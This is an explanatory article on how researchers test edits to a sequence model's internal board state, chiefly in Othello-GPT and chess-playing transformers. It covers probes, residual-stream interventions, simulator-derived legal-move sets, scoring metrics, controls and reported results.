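# Testing edits to a sequence model's internal world state against a simulator

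## Background: sequence models, world states and the simulator test

A sequence model is a program that takes in a sequence of symbols, such as words, game moves or lines of code, and predicts the next one. Many sequences describe a situation indirectly. A list of chess moves determines where every piece stands, even though the list doesn't show the board. If a chest in a story holds only a key and somebody takes it, the chest is empty, even if the story doesn't say so. The situation a sequence describes at a given point is its world state. A model that predicts such sequences well may hold an internal record of the world state, or it may rely only on correlations among the symbols.

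Researchers can test whether a network keeps a record of the world state by changing numbers inside the network so that the record, if there is one, describes a different situation. They leave the input alone and look at what the network now predicts. In a board game, or any small world with exact rules, a program called the simulator (a game engine, for example) can work out what should follow from the altered situation. Researchers then check how closely the edited model's predictions agree with the simulator's. For example, if they change the colour of one disc on an Othello board inside the model, the model's predictions should change for all the legal moves that depend on that disc.

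### From a list of moves to a next move

Most of the models in this research are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small one to continue games of Othello and named it Othello-GPT. Each game is written as a sequence of words from a vocabulary of 60, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). A4 is word 4 and H6 is word 58. The model receives only these words, with no board, colours or rules, and nothing in the input marks B4 and C4 as neighbours. The larger of its two training sets held 20 million games of random legal moves.

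The network first replaces each move with a vector of 512 numbers, which starts out random and changes during training. Eight layers then process these vectors in turn. In each layer, an attention step brings information to the current position from earlier moves, never from later ones, and a further step processes each position separately. After the last layer, a linear classifier turns the vector at the latest position into 60 scores, which are converted into probabilities for the next move. Training compares these probabilities with the move that comes next in the game and adjusts the network's weights so that this move would have scored higher.

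When games are random, no model can predict the actual next move, so it can only learn which moves are legal. It does best by spreading its probability over those moves and giving the others none. Othello-GPT came close to this, and its top choice was illegal in only 0.01% of cases.

The layers all work on a common vector. At each position in the sequence, the transformer carries one vector from the bottom of the network to the top, and each component reads from it and adds its own result back in. This vector is the residual stream, and later papers usually cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, for the idea. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a channel through which components in different layers communicate. Leaving out some technical steps, the stream at position t changes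 from one layer to the next like this:

x(t, next layer) = x(t, this layer) + whatever the next layer computes from positions 1 to t

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what it writes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. If Othello-GPT represents the board internally, the residual stream is the natural place to look. The numbers in the stream are activations, the values a network computes while it processes an input. After training, the network's weights stay the same for every input.

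### A readable state need not be a used one

Researchers usually look for a world state with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of that state from the model's activations. For Othello, they run the model on many games and save the residual stream after each move, while an ordinary program computes the true board. They then train a classifier for each square to predict whether it is black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of weights, so each of the three classes corresponds to one direction in the 512-dimensional space. A nonlinear probe adds one small hidden layer between the activations and the output. If the probe predicts correctly on positions it wasn't trained on, the activation vector contains the information.

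Probes have to stay small. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough classifier could compute the board from any vector that preserves the moves, and its accuracy would not show that the model had computed the board.

Even a small, accurate probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a network whose activations have two parts, with the world state in the first and later layers reading only the second. A probe on the first part would succeed, but the world state stored there would not affect any prediction. They consider this plausible because, in a space with very many dimensions, some linear map is likely to recover some simple fact about the world whether or not the rest of the network needs it.

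In the Othello experiments, Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. These probes got 27 to 29% of squares wrong, while always answering "empty" gets about 47% wrong. So part of the board is readable in a network that has learned nothing and whose top move is illegal 93% of the time. The network's random arithmetic on the moves preserves some information about the board, and the probe picks it up. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review years of probing work that catalogued what activations contain, and they urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

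### Editing the activations

*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess reasoning, distinguishes correlational from causal evidence. Correlational evidence shows that an internal quantity varies with some property, while causal evidence shows that changing only that quantity changes the output as predicted. An activation edit is meant to provide causal evidence. It changes the activations during a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) and leaves the input and weights unchanged.

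In a well-known early example, Radford and colleagues found in 2017 that a single neuron in a network for predicting Amazon reviews tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When they held the neuron at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they held it at one, positive text. People judged whether that edit had its one expected effect, but a change to a board position has many effects at once.

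There is more than one way to write a new board into the residual stream. The simplest takes the direction w that a linear probe associates with, say, "D5 is white", and adds it to the activations:

x′ = x + α · w / ‖w‖

Here α sets how hard the edit pushes. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) edits an Othello model in this way, and *MetaOthello* (2026), which trains transformers on several variants of the game, does much the same. The original Othello-GPT edits relied on a nonlinear probe, which has no single direction to add, so they used gradient descent:

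x′ ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′) / ∂x

In this formula, p(x) is the probe's reading of the activations, B′ is the board the researchers want, and L measures the gap between the two. The researchers keep the probe fixed and adjust the activations step by step until it reads B′.

One such change in one layer may not last, because later layers still take in information from earlier positions in the game, and that information describes the old board. Li and colleagues observed a case in which the next layer undid the change, so they edited the latest position at a chosen layer and again at every layer after it. *MetaOthello* adds its vector at every layer and notes that this steers the model most strongly, but possibly too strongly.

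Researchers came to combine probes, edits and simulators within about two years. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) probed language models for the state of beakers, chests and keys in short texts, and found that altering those internal states had predictable effects on the text that followed. The same year, Toshniwal and colleagues showed that models trained on chess transcripts predict legal moves accurately and seem to track the board, but did not examine how the models represent it internally. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues combined all three methods in Othello, a game with simple rules. They edited a square in the internal board state of their model, Othello-GPT, and compared its predictions with the full set of legal moves on the new board.

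### Othello and a worked edit

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Here, a square's letter gives its row, counting from the top, and its number gives its column. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, white starts with discs on D5 and E4, and black moves first.

A player must place a disc on an empty square where it traps at least one opposing disc. The new disc traps an unbroken run of opposing discs when the run lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour along a row, column or diagonal. A move needs to trap discs in only one of the eight directions, but all the discs it traps turn over. A player with no such move passes. The game ends when neither side can move, and the side with more discs wins.

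Suppose black opens with C5. The white disc on D5 now sits between C5 and E5, so it turns black. Black holds C5, D4, D5 and E5, white holds only E4, and it is white's turn. This is the true state, B. Now suppose that researchers edit the model's record so that D5 is white again and every other square stays the same. This is the edited state, B′. The middle of the two boards looks like this, with x for black, o for white and + for a legal move for white:

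```
   True state B          Edited state B′

     3 4 5 6                3 4 5 6
 B   . . . .            B   . . + .
 C   . + x +            C   . + x .
 D   . x x .            D   + x o .
 E   . o x +            E   . o x +
 F   . . . .            F   . . + .
```

White has three legal moves on the first board (C4, C6, E6) and five on the second (B5, C4, D3, E6, F5). Each move is legal because of a single line of discs.

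| White's move | Line of discs | In B | In B′ | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | C6, D5, E4 | legal | illegal | D5 was the black disc to trap, and it is now white |
| B5 | B5, C5, D5 | illegal | legal | D5 is now a white disc at the far end, with black C5 between |
| D3 | D3, D4, D5 | illegal | legal | the same, with black D4 between |
| F5 | F5, E5, D5 | illegal | legal | the same, with black E5 between |
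| C4 | C4, D4, E4 | legal | legal | the line does not pass through D5 |
| E6 | E6, E5, E4 | legal | legal | the line does not pass through D5 |

The disc was the piece to capture on the C6 diagonal, and it is now the anchor that makes a capture possible on the three new lines. A network could handle these two roles with separate mechanisms, so an edit might well remove C6 without adding B5, D3 or F5.

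### What the simulator contributes

The consequence set of a state is the simulator's list of correct predictions for it. In a board game, this is the set of legal next moves. To run the test, researchers give the model a real game, choose a B′, edit the activations to match it, and compare the model's new predictions with the consequence set of B′. If the predictions fit B′ and no longer fit B, the record had a causal effect on them.

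The list needs to be complete. Someone who flips D5 with the C6 diagonal in mind will expect C6 to vanish and might check only that. F5 is easier to miss because it lies on the far side of another disc. Suppose that after the edit C6 loses its probability, B5 and D3 gain some, and F5 stays near zero. Someone who checked only C6 would call this a success, but the full list shows a partial effect, because the prediction for F5 still matches the old board.

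C4 and E6 are also useful because the edit should leave them unchanged. *The Weight of Silence* warns that an effect seen under only one kind of intervention may be a side effect of that intervention. An edit that scrambled the activations might well remove C6, but it would be unlikely to keep C4 and E6 and add exactly the right three moves.

The simulator needs only the arrangement of discs and whose turn it is, so it also works on boards that no game can reach, such as the B′ above. Every legal first move leaves four black discs and one white, but B′ has three black and two white. No game in the training data could have passed through B′, so the model cannot have memorised what comes next.

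The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues has a formula that fits this comparison. Let z be the activations at some layer, f₂ the rest of the network, and g the probe that maps z to a world state. Let h pick out the aspect of the output that is of interest, here which moves the model treats as legal. The world model has a causal role if there is a function φ₂ from world states to that aspect such that

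h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

The equation means that running the rest of the network gives the same result as reading off the board and working out the answer from it. In Othello, the simulator computes φ₂, so it does not have to be guessed. According to the paper, the equation will probably hold only approximately in real networks, and it also makes sense to check it on activations that no input would produce. Edited activations are often of this kind.

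Few settings supply φ₂ so easily. The researchers had to ask people to judge the mood of a product review. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) avoids this problem by testing transformers on random processes that the experimenters specify exactly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) starts with geometry, algebra and games because the target is well defined there.

A simulator, however, implements the rules of the game and does not show how the network works. After the edit, the model still has "C5" as its input, which implies that D5 is black, so the record and the transcript contradict each other. A model that relies on the record for some predictions and on the transcript for others will make some predictions that fit the record and others that fit the transcript. So will a model whose later layers have partly undone the edit. The simulator shows exactly which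 predictions are wrong for B′, but finding out why requires further experiments.

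## Choosing the edited states and scoring the predictions

### What the simulator needs to know

A researcher must specify an edited state in full before a simulator can list its consequences. This is easy in Othello, because the researcher can flip one disc and leave the other squares and the side to move unchanged.

The state of a chess game includes more than the arrangement of pieces. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) presents a benchmark in which networks reconstruct the exact state of a game from its moves. It describes each state with 75 labels. The first 64 give the contents of the squares. The other 11 give the side to move (one label), the castling moves still open to each side (four), the square of any possible en passant capture (two) and two move counters (four). Castling moves the king and a rook together, and a player loses the right to it once either piece has moved.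 In an en passant capture, a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one. Whether these moves are allowed depends on earlier moves, which the arrangement of pieces doesn't show.

The probes used to edit chess models cover only the contents of the squares. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) uses a linear probe for each square to sort its contents into 13 classes: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in two colours. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) uses the same 13 classes. An edit made with such a probe leaves castling rights unspecified. Suppose a researcher puts a white rook back on h1 after the real rook has left. White cannot castle on that side if the researcher copies the rights from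 the real game, but may be able to if the researcher infers them from a king and rook standing on their home squares. A mismatch between model and simulator about castling could therefore come from how the researcher set the castling rights.

Removing a piece causes fewer problems of this kind, unless the piece is a king. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that a board with one king missing can match the true board on more than 98% of squares and still be unplayable. So a test that removes whatever piece the model is about to move needs a rule for kings.

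Text games pose a different difficulty because their simulators usually store a state as a list of facts, so an edit can leave two facts that contradict each other. *ALFWorld* (2020), which pairs text games with simulated household tasks, uses an engine called TextWorld, where "the microwave is closed" and "the microwave is open" are separate facts. When the player opens the microwave, the engine replaces the first with the second. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) also builds its games in TextWorld and uses open, closed and locked as three separate facts about a door or container. If a researcher adds "the chest is open" but forgets to delete "the chest is closed", a rule for taking things out of open chests and a rule for opening closed ones would both apply. The simulator may still return a consequence set, but a model's agreement with that set would mean very little.

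The opposite mistake is to delete "closed" without adding "open". The result depends on how the simulator treats missing facts, and *Grounding Predicates through Actions* (2021) describes the two conventions. Under a closed-world assumption, any fact missing from the list is false, so the chest is neither open nor closed. Under an open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown, so a state needs separate lists of true and false facts. A researcher who opens the chest must then also add "closed" to the list of false facts. Otherwise the state allows the chest to be both open and closed.

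Activation edits can be incomplete too. To delete a white pawn from c2, Karvonen subtracts the probe's direction for "white pawn on c2" from the residual stream. This pushes the activations away from a pawn without pushing them towards an empty square, although the simulator's board has c2 empty. (Karvonen also tried adding the direction for an empty square. Both methods worked, and subtraction alone worked best.) For Othello, Kenneth Li and colleagues tried a version of their gradient method that also covers the squares they wanted to keep:

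L = Σ over changed squares (mismatch with B′) + β · Σ over unchanged squares (mismatch with B)

With β at zero, nothing in this formula keeps the other 63 squares unchanged. Values up to 0.9 showed no clear benefit. Whatever β is, the simulator's B′ differs from B in exactly one square, but the edit may not change exactly one square in the model's record.

### Boards that no game can reach

A state is reachable if some legal sequence of moves leads to it. Li and colleagues built two sets of 1,000 test cases. Each case consists of a partial game, a square and the new contents for that square. They describe the positions in the "natural" set as reachable and those in the "unnatural" set as unreachable. They meant the unnatural set to be the harder test, since by definition it is far from anything in training.

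Using an unreachable board rules out memorisation, but it also makes failure harder to interpret. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) gives an extreme case, a model trained on a variant of Othello in which discs never turn over. Every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. The simulator can still work out which moves would be legal if one disc had the other colour, but no game in the training data contains such a board. A model could predict all of these games perfectly without representing colour separately from square, so it is unsurprising that the paper's edits fail on this variant.

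If a board is reachable, a real transcript leads to it, so researchers can run the model on that transcript and see what it predicts without an edit. It's often hard to tell whether a board is reachable, though. Counting discs was enough for the edited board after C5, but after twenty moves there are 24 discs, many mixtures of colours are possible, and somebody may have to search for a game that ends in the right position. Brodjian and colleagues flip one disc after a real 20-move opening and note that the resulting board might be unreachable. They say their test inherits this property from Li and colleagues' implementation. So it is perhaps safest to read "natural" as describing the position before the edit. Brodjian and colleagues score reachable and unreachable boards separately, which avoids relying on the label.

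Reachable boards can also be very unfamiliar. Walker and Lyons test their chess networks on human games and on games of uniformly random legal moves. On human games, accuracy largely levels off at a moderate network size. On random games cut to the same lengths, differences between architectures persist up to the largest size they tried. Every position in the random games is reachable, but few resemble positions from human play. For a model trained on human games, it therefore helps to know how far B′ lies from normal play as well as whether it is reachable.

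Another way to get a new state is to combine parts of the network's encodings of two real inputs. Belinda Li and colleagues did this with two texts about beakers, one in which the first beaker ends up empty and one in which the second does. They copied the encoding of the second beaker from the text where it ends up empty into the encoding of the other text. The intended state has both beakers empty, which neither text describes but another ordinary text could.

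### How the choice of edit sets the null baseline

The null baseline is the score of the unedited model's predictions against B′. If an edit changes no legal moves, the unedited model is already right about B′, and the test can't distinguish a successful edit from no edit. Brodjian and colleagues skip such cases. Among the rest, edits that change more of what the model predicts give a worse null baseline and leave more room for improvement.

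The chess studies by Karvonen and by Davis and colleagues both change a lot with each edit by removing a piece that the model is about to move. Judged against the board without that piece, the unedited models score about 41% in both studies. Davis and colleagues say this is because their model puts about 60% of its probability on its top move, which becomes illegal when the piece is removed.

Removing a random piece would have given a very different number. Suppose a model puts 2% of its probability on moves by a certain knight, and the legality of its other predicted moves doesn't depend on that knight. If researchers remove the knight, the unedited model already has 98% of its probability on moves that are legal in the new position, so a paper could report 98% even if the edit did nothing.

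In Othello the baseline is an error count, so higher is worse. Li and colleagues report baselines of 2.68 errors per case for one test set and 2.59 for the other. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, edited the same model and got baselines of 2.72 for flipping a disc and 2.73 for erasing one. When they edited only discs that the latest move had turned over, the baseline fell to 1.69. An error of 0.5 after editing would be an 82% reduction from the 2.72 baseline but a 70% reduction from the 1.69 baseline, so the edited error is hard to interpret without its baseline.

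### Six metrics

Let A′ be the consequence set of the edited state (the legal moves on B′) and N the number of moves in it. Let p(m) be the probability the edited model gives to move m, and T the set of the model's N highest-ranked moves.

Top-N error, the main metric in Othello, counts the moves that belong to one of these sets and not to the other:

top-N error = |T \ A′| + |A′ \ T|

The first term counts false positives, the moves in the top N that are illegal on B′. The second counts false negatives, the legal moves that the top N leaves out. The top N and the set of legal moves both have N members. If they share k moves, each has N − k left over, so there are as many false positives as false negatives and the error is 2(N − k), or 2 for each wrong move.

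The lowest mean error that Li and colleagues report on their natural set is 0.12, or 120 errors in 1,000 cases. Each wrong move counts as two errors, so at most 60 cases, or 6%, contain a wrong move. The mean doesn't show whether 60 cases have one wrong move each or 20 cases have three.

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) used a closely related metric, R-Precision, earlier. The paper gives a model the starting square of a piece and scores its predictions for the ending square. If R ending squares are legal, R-Precision is the share of the model's R highest-ranked predictions that are legal, which is k/N in the notation used here.

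F1 combines precision, the share of predicted moves that are legal, with recall, the share of legal moves that the model predicts:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

When the predictions are the top N moves for a state with N legal moves, and k of them are legal, precision, recall and F1 all equal k/N. Unlike the top-N error, F1 adjusts for the number of legal moves. With one wrong prediction, F1 is 0.5 if there are two legal moves and 0.9 if there are ten, while the error is 2 in both cases. Li and colleagues report F1 as an alternative and find the same trend as with the error.

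Precision and recall differ when the two sets differ in size. Harang and colleagues use them to compare two chess positions by the moves each allows. On the boards after C5, B has three legal moves and B′ has five. They share two, so B's moves have a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/5 against those of B′. Harang and colleagues also compare whole sequences of moves, which reveals differences that don't appear in the next move. For example, a flipped disc may leave the current legal moves unchanged but affect which moves are legal three moves later. A test that scores only one step ahead has to leave such a case out.

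Divergence from a uniform distribution uses the probabilities themselves instead of their ranking. Let u be the distribution that gives 1/N to every legal move on B′ and zero to the rest. Li and colleagues measure how far the model's output lies from it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This measure has two directions. In one of them, any probability on an illegal move makes the result infinite, and a network of this kind always leaves a little there. The other direction stays finite:

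D(u‖p) = Σ over m in A′ of (1/N) · log[(1/N) / p(m)]

The score is zero only when the model gives each of the N legal moves a probability of exactly 1/N. If M is the total probability on legal moves, the score equals −log M, which penalizes probability on illegal moves, plus a term that penalizes spreading M unevenly among the legal ones. A legal move with almost no probability therefore raises the score a lot, even if every other legal move gets exactly 1/N.

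The legal-move rate of sampled moves is closer to ordinary play. Karvonen draws five moves from the edited model in each of 5,000 positions and counts how many are legal:

legal-move rate = (number of sampled moves in A′) / (number of sampled moves)

The sampling temperature is 1.0, so each move appears with the probability the model gives it. Sampling suits this model because it predicts moves one character at a time, and a move such as Nf3 takes several predictions.

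Legal-move probability mass gives the quantity that sampling estimates, with no sampling noise, when each move is one prediction:

legal mass = Σ over m in A′ of p(m)

Davis and colleagues defined this metric for a chess model that predicts a move's starting square and then its ending square. They sum the probability of every prediction that can form part of a legal move. For the starting square, the metric therefore measures only how much probability the model assigns to pieces that can move, whether a piece has one legal move or ten.

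Similarity to a real transcript takes its standard from the model itself. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, take an Othello game and two possible next moves, which lead to two boards. They run the model on both versions. Then they edit its activations after the second move so that they fit the board after the first, and compare the resulting scores for all moves (the network's output before conversion to probabilities) with those from the real first version:

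similarity = (s_edited · s_real) / (‖s_edited‖ ‖s_real‖)

The similarity between two lists of scores is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 when they point the same way. The reference is the similarity between the scores for the two versions of the board with no edit. It is needed because the two versions share most of their discs, so the model's scores for them may already be quite similar.

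The method can carry over the model's preferences and mistakes, because the target is whatever the same model predicts on the real board. It can't show that those predictions are right, so it needs a separate check against the simulator. It also works only for reachable states. Adding the same number to every score changes the cosine, even though the probabilities stay the same.

### Scoring the position after C5

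The predictions in this part are invented to illustrate how the scores are calculated. After C5, white's legal moves on the true board B are C4, C6 and E6. On the edited board B′, where D5 is white again, they are B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5.

The null baseline scores the unedited model's predictions against the legal moves on B′. An ideal unedited model gives C4, C6 and E6 a probability of 1/3 each. Two of these moves are legal on B′, so its legal mass there is 2/3. The top-5 error requires five moves, but the model gives only three any real probability, so two fillers come from the moves near zero. If both fillers are illegal on B′, the false positives are C6 and the two fillers, the false negatives are B5, D3 and F5, and the error is 6, even though only four moves differ between the two boards. If one filler happens to be legal on B′, the error drops to 4 even though the prediction is no better.

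Suppose an edit works partially and the model puts a third of its probability on each of C4, D3 and E6. All three are legal on B′, so the legal mass is 1.0. But the model's top five moves include two illegal moves in place of the legal moves B5 and F5. The two illegal moves and the two missed moves give a top-5 error of 4.

| Model's prediction | Legal mass on B | Legal mass on B′ | Top-5 error on B′ | Removed moves gone | Added moves present | Unchanged legal moves kept |
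|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited: C4, C6, E6 equally | 1.0 | 0.67 | 6 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Partial edit: C4, D3, E6 equally | 0.67 | 1.0 | 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Everything on C4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Full edit: all five equally | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

(The errors assume wrong fillers. In the last three columns, a move counts as present if it has at least 0.1 of the probability, half of what a perfect model would give it on B′.)

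Legal mass measures precision, the share of the model's predicted probability that falls on legal moves. A model can therefore score 1.0 by predicting very few moves, as long as they are legal. The third row is the clearest case. An edit that put all the probability on C4 would have a legal mass of 1.0 on both boards without adding any of the three new moves. Sampling has the same weakness, since five draws would all give C4.

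Top-N error measures completeness, but it doesn't measure how much total probability the model gives to illegal moves. Suppose each of the five legal moves gets a probability of 0.12 and the other 55 moves share the remaining 0.4, about 0.007 each. The legal moves rank highest, so the error is 0, but a move sampled from the model would be illegal 40% of the time. Both metrics should therefore be reported together.

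Both faults increase the divergence, but its size depends heavily on probabilities close to zero. If those probabilities were exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite for both the unedited model and the partial edit. If the network assigns a probability of 0.001 to each of the 57 moves outside its top three, the divergence (with natural logarithms) is about 3.0 before the partial edit and 1.8 after it.

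The last three columns separate errors that a single total combines. The edit should remove C6, add B5, D3 and F5, and keep C4 and E6. The other 54 moves are illegal on both boards and should stay that way. The partial edit removes C6 and keeps C4 and E6, but it adds only one of the three new moves, which gives a top-5 error of 4. A model that kept C6, lost C4 and E6, and added all three new moves would also get 4, with another illegal move filling its top five, even though it would be wrong on the moves that the partial edit got right.

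Checking whether a removed move is still in the top N is too coarse a test. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) points out that an Othello model gives illegal moves so little probability that a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above them all. In the partial edit, C6 could fall from 0.33 to 0.01 and still take one of the filler places. The paper therefore also counts how often an intervention pushes a move below 10%, 5% or 1% of its original probability.

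Brodjian and colleagues separate the changed moves from the output as a whole. Their Edit Index looks only at squares where the flip changes whether a move is legal. Let d(B′) be the root-mean-square distance, over those squares, between the edited prediction and the correct one for B′, and d(B) the distance to the correct one for B:

Edit Index = [d(B) − d(B′)] / [d(B) + d(B′)]

It runs from −1, a perfect match with the true board, to +1, a perfect match with the edited one. Edit Fidelity covers all squares:

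Edit Fidelity = 1 − (edited model's error on B′) / (unedited model's error on B′)

A score of 0 means the edited model predicts no better than the unedited one, and 1 means a perfect prediction. An edit counts as successful if its Index reaches +0.4 and its Fidelity reaches 0.25. If the correct prediction gives every legal move equal probability, the partial edit gets a Fidelity of 0.29 but an Index of only +0.20. It therefore passes on Fidelity, which covers the whole output, but fails on the Index, which covers the squares that were supposed to change. Because the Index averages C6 with B5, D3 and F5, it would not show that the edit handled removal better than addition.

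### Controls

The null baseline gives the score of doing nothing. It doesn't exclude the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would have had a similar effect. Davis and colleagues test this with a random vector. They add each edit vector u to the residual stream x in the form

x′ = x + η · (‖LayerNorm(x)‖ / ‖u‖) · u

where LayerNorm is a rescaling step inside the network and η is 0.5. Because the formula divides by the length of u, the random vector and the probe's vector push equally hard. The random one changed the model's top choice in little more than 1% of cases.

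A random direction is a useful control but a fairly easy one to beat. In a space of 768 dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction that the network uses, so it may hardly change the board record. A tougher comparison would use the probe's vector for another square, which changes the record in the wrong place. Davis and colleagues include another demanding control, a vector that the same model produced six tokens later in the same game. Its contents are realistic, but it reflects many more changes than the removal of one piece.

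Control interventions can have sizeable effects. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, interventions on the selected neurons lowered the probability of the chosen legal move by nearly twice as much, on average, as the control interventions did. Without the controls, a reader would have credited the whole drop to the selected neurons.

An editing experiment also needs to measure ordinary variation between positions. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which studies how to detect rule violations in Othello-GPT, matches each case with two legal controls. Comparing the two controls shows how large a difference appears when no rule is broken. An editing experiment could similarly compare the model's outputs on two unedited games that reach similar boards.

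Scores on the original state B show whether predictions have moved away from the old board as well as towards the new one. Some moves are legal on both boards, so this score should stay above zero even after a perfect edit. For a model that spreads its probability evenly, the right value is the number of shared moves divided by N, which is 2/5 in the C5 example. The right value can be much higher when researchers remove a chess piece, because most moves that are legal without the piece were also legal with it. Moving another piece onto the vacated square is one exception. Over 80% of the moves made by Karvonen's edited models are still legal on the original board, but that alone doesn't show that the edits failed. Moves that are legal on only one of the boards are the informative ones for judging an edit.

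The last control is the model's ordinary error rate. An edit can't be expected to make a model better at the rules than it normally is, so its score on real positions serves as a ceiling. Davis and colleagues' model puts 99.7% of its probability on legal moves when nobody edits it. With both ends of the scale known, the result becomes a share:

gap closed = (edited score − null baseline) / (ceiling − null baseline)

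Karvonen's larger model has a null baseline of 40.5%, an edited score of 92.0% and a ceiling of 99.9%, so the edit closes 87% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling.

The ceiling depends on how long the test runs. *From States to Dynamics* had Othello-GPT play 1,000 games by itself, and 885 were legal throughout. If the errors were spread evenly over the roughly 59 moves of a game, the error rate would be about 0.2% per move. This is negligible when researchers score one prediction after an edit, but not when they follow the edited model to the end of the game. The ceiling is also measured on familiar positions. The model might do worse on an unreachable B′ even if the edit wrote the new state perfectly, and researchers can't check this because no transcript leads to B′.

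### Models trained on human games

A network trained to predict the next move gets its lowest average loss when its probabilities match how often each move follows in the training data. Othello-GPT was trained on random games, so it should give every legal move on a board the same probability. It is therefore fair to score its predictions for completeness, meaning whether they include every legal move. For example, giving F5 a probability near zero on a board where F5 is legal counts as an error.

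In human chess games, the best prediction is the distribution of moves that people play. If a queen can take a defended pawn, the capture is legal but loses the queen, so hardly anyone plays it. A well-trained model should give that move very little probability, perhaps no more than it gives illegal moves. The top-N error would count the missing capture as a false negative, and the divergence from a uniform distribution would penalise the model for learning its data well. Both metrics would give an unedited model bad scores on the original board, so a bad score after an edit would show little about the edit.

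Legal mass and sampled moves don't have this problem, so they suit the chess experiments. But because they measure precision, a chess model that stops predicting moves for a removed piece gets a high score whether or not it accounts for the lines that the removal opened.

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* suggests a way to test completeness. In one of its tasks, the researchers give the model the starting square of any piece that can legally move, including pieces the model would never have chosen, and the model has to predict an ending square. Repeating this for each piece on an edited board would test far more of the consequence set, a few squares at a time. The model's preferences would still affect which ending squares it predicts, but they could no longer exclude a piece altogether. For reachable boards, another option is the similarity metric of Hazineh and colleagues,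 since both outputs it compares contain the same preferences.

Training on human games also affects the ceiling. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on championship games and another on random games. The championship version's top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, against 0.01% for the random-game version. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found that the difference grows sharply when games leave the usual lines of play. Its test occasionally replaces the model's chosen move with a random legal one and counts the games that stay legal. With no replacements, both versions completed every game. The championship version completed 66% of games when 1% of moves were replaced and 5% when 10% were replaced. The random-game version completed at least 97% at both rates.

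Strategy may not be the only reason, because the championship set is also far smaller, with about 140,000 games. Karvonen suspected that this explained the weak results with human Othello, and trained on 16 million human chess games instead. Still, removing a piece from the board also departs from the usual paths of play. For a model trained on human games, a ceiling measured on ordinary positions may therefore be too high, and scores on real games with a few random moves mixed in would give a fairer ceiling.

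## Edits to the board state in Othello models

Most edits to Othello models use the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, or a close copy of it. The main results date from 2022 to 2024. Papers from 2025 and 2026 test the same kind of edit with other probes and other rules.

### Gradient descent through a nonlinear probe

Li and colleagues published the first of these edits in 2022. They used a nonlinear probe because their linear probes misread at least 20% of squares at every layer, while a probe with one hidden layer misread as few as 1.7%. For each test case, the edit goes as follows:

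1. Run the model on the partial game up to a chosen starting layer, and take the vector at the latest move.
2. Compare the probe's reading of the target square with the contents that square has in B′.
3. Move the vector a small distance in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and do this several times.
4. Run the next layer on the changed vector.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at every later layer. The changed vector at the last layer gives the predictions.

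Step 5 keeps later layers from restoring the old board with information from earlier moves. In one case, Li and colleagues flip the disc on C4 at layer 5, but the probe reads the old colour again at layer 6. After they also edit later layers, the old colour no longer returns.

The starting layer also matters. Early layers represent the board poorly (the nonlinear probe misreads 11.3% of squares after layer 1 and 3.4% after layer 4), and Li and colleagues consider it risky to edit them. If the edit starts too late, the probe reads B′, but the network has too few layers left to compute the new legal moves. They got their lowest errors by starting at layer 4, which means editing five layers. Starting at layer 5 gave 0.22 errors per case on the natural set, nearly twice as many, although they call layer 5 the best starting point in an appendix.

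The edit continues to the last layer, but editing only the deepest layers isn't enough. It should be enough if the gradient steps simply wrote the new moves into the output. Li and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on world models that an edit at a single layer also has some effect. They compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers build up the board while also using it. On this view, controlling the board may require edits at several layers, even though one layer may be enough to read it.

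When the edit started at layer 4, the mean top-N error fell from 2.68 to 0.12 on the 1,000 cases that Li and colleagues describe as reachable, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the 1,000 they describe as unreachable. Oddly, the final error was lower on the unreachable set, which they meant to be harder. The difference is small in absolute terms, though, since at most 60 cases in the first set and 30 in the second contain a wrong move.

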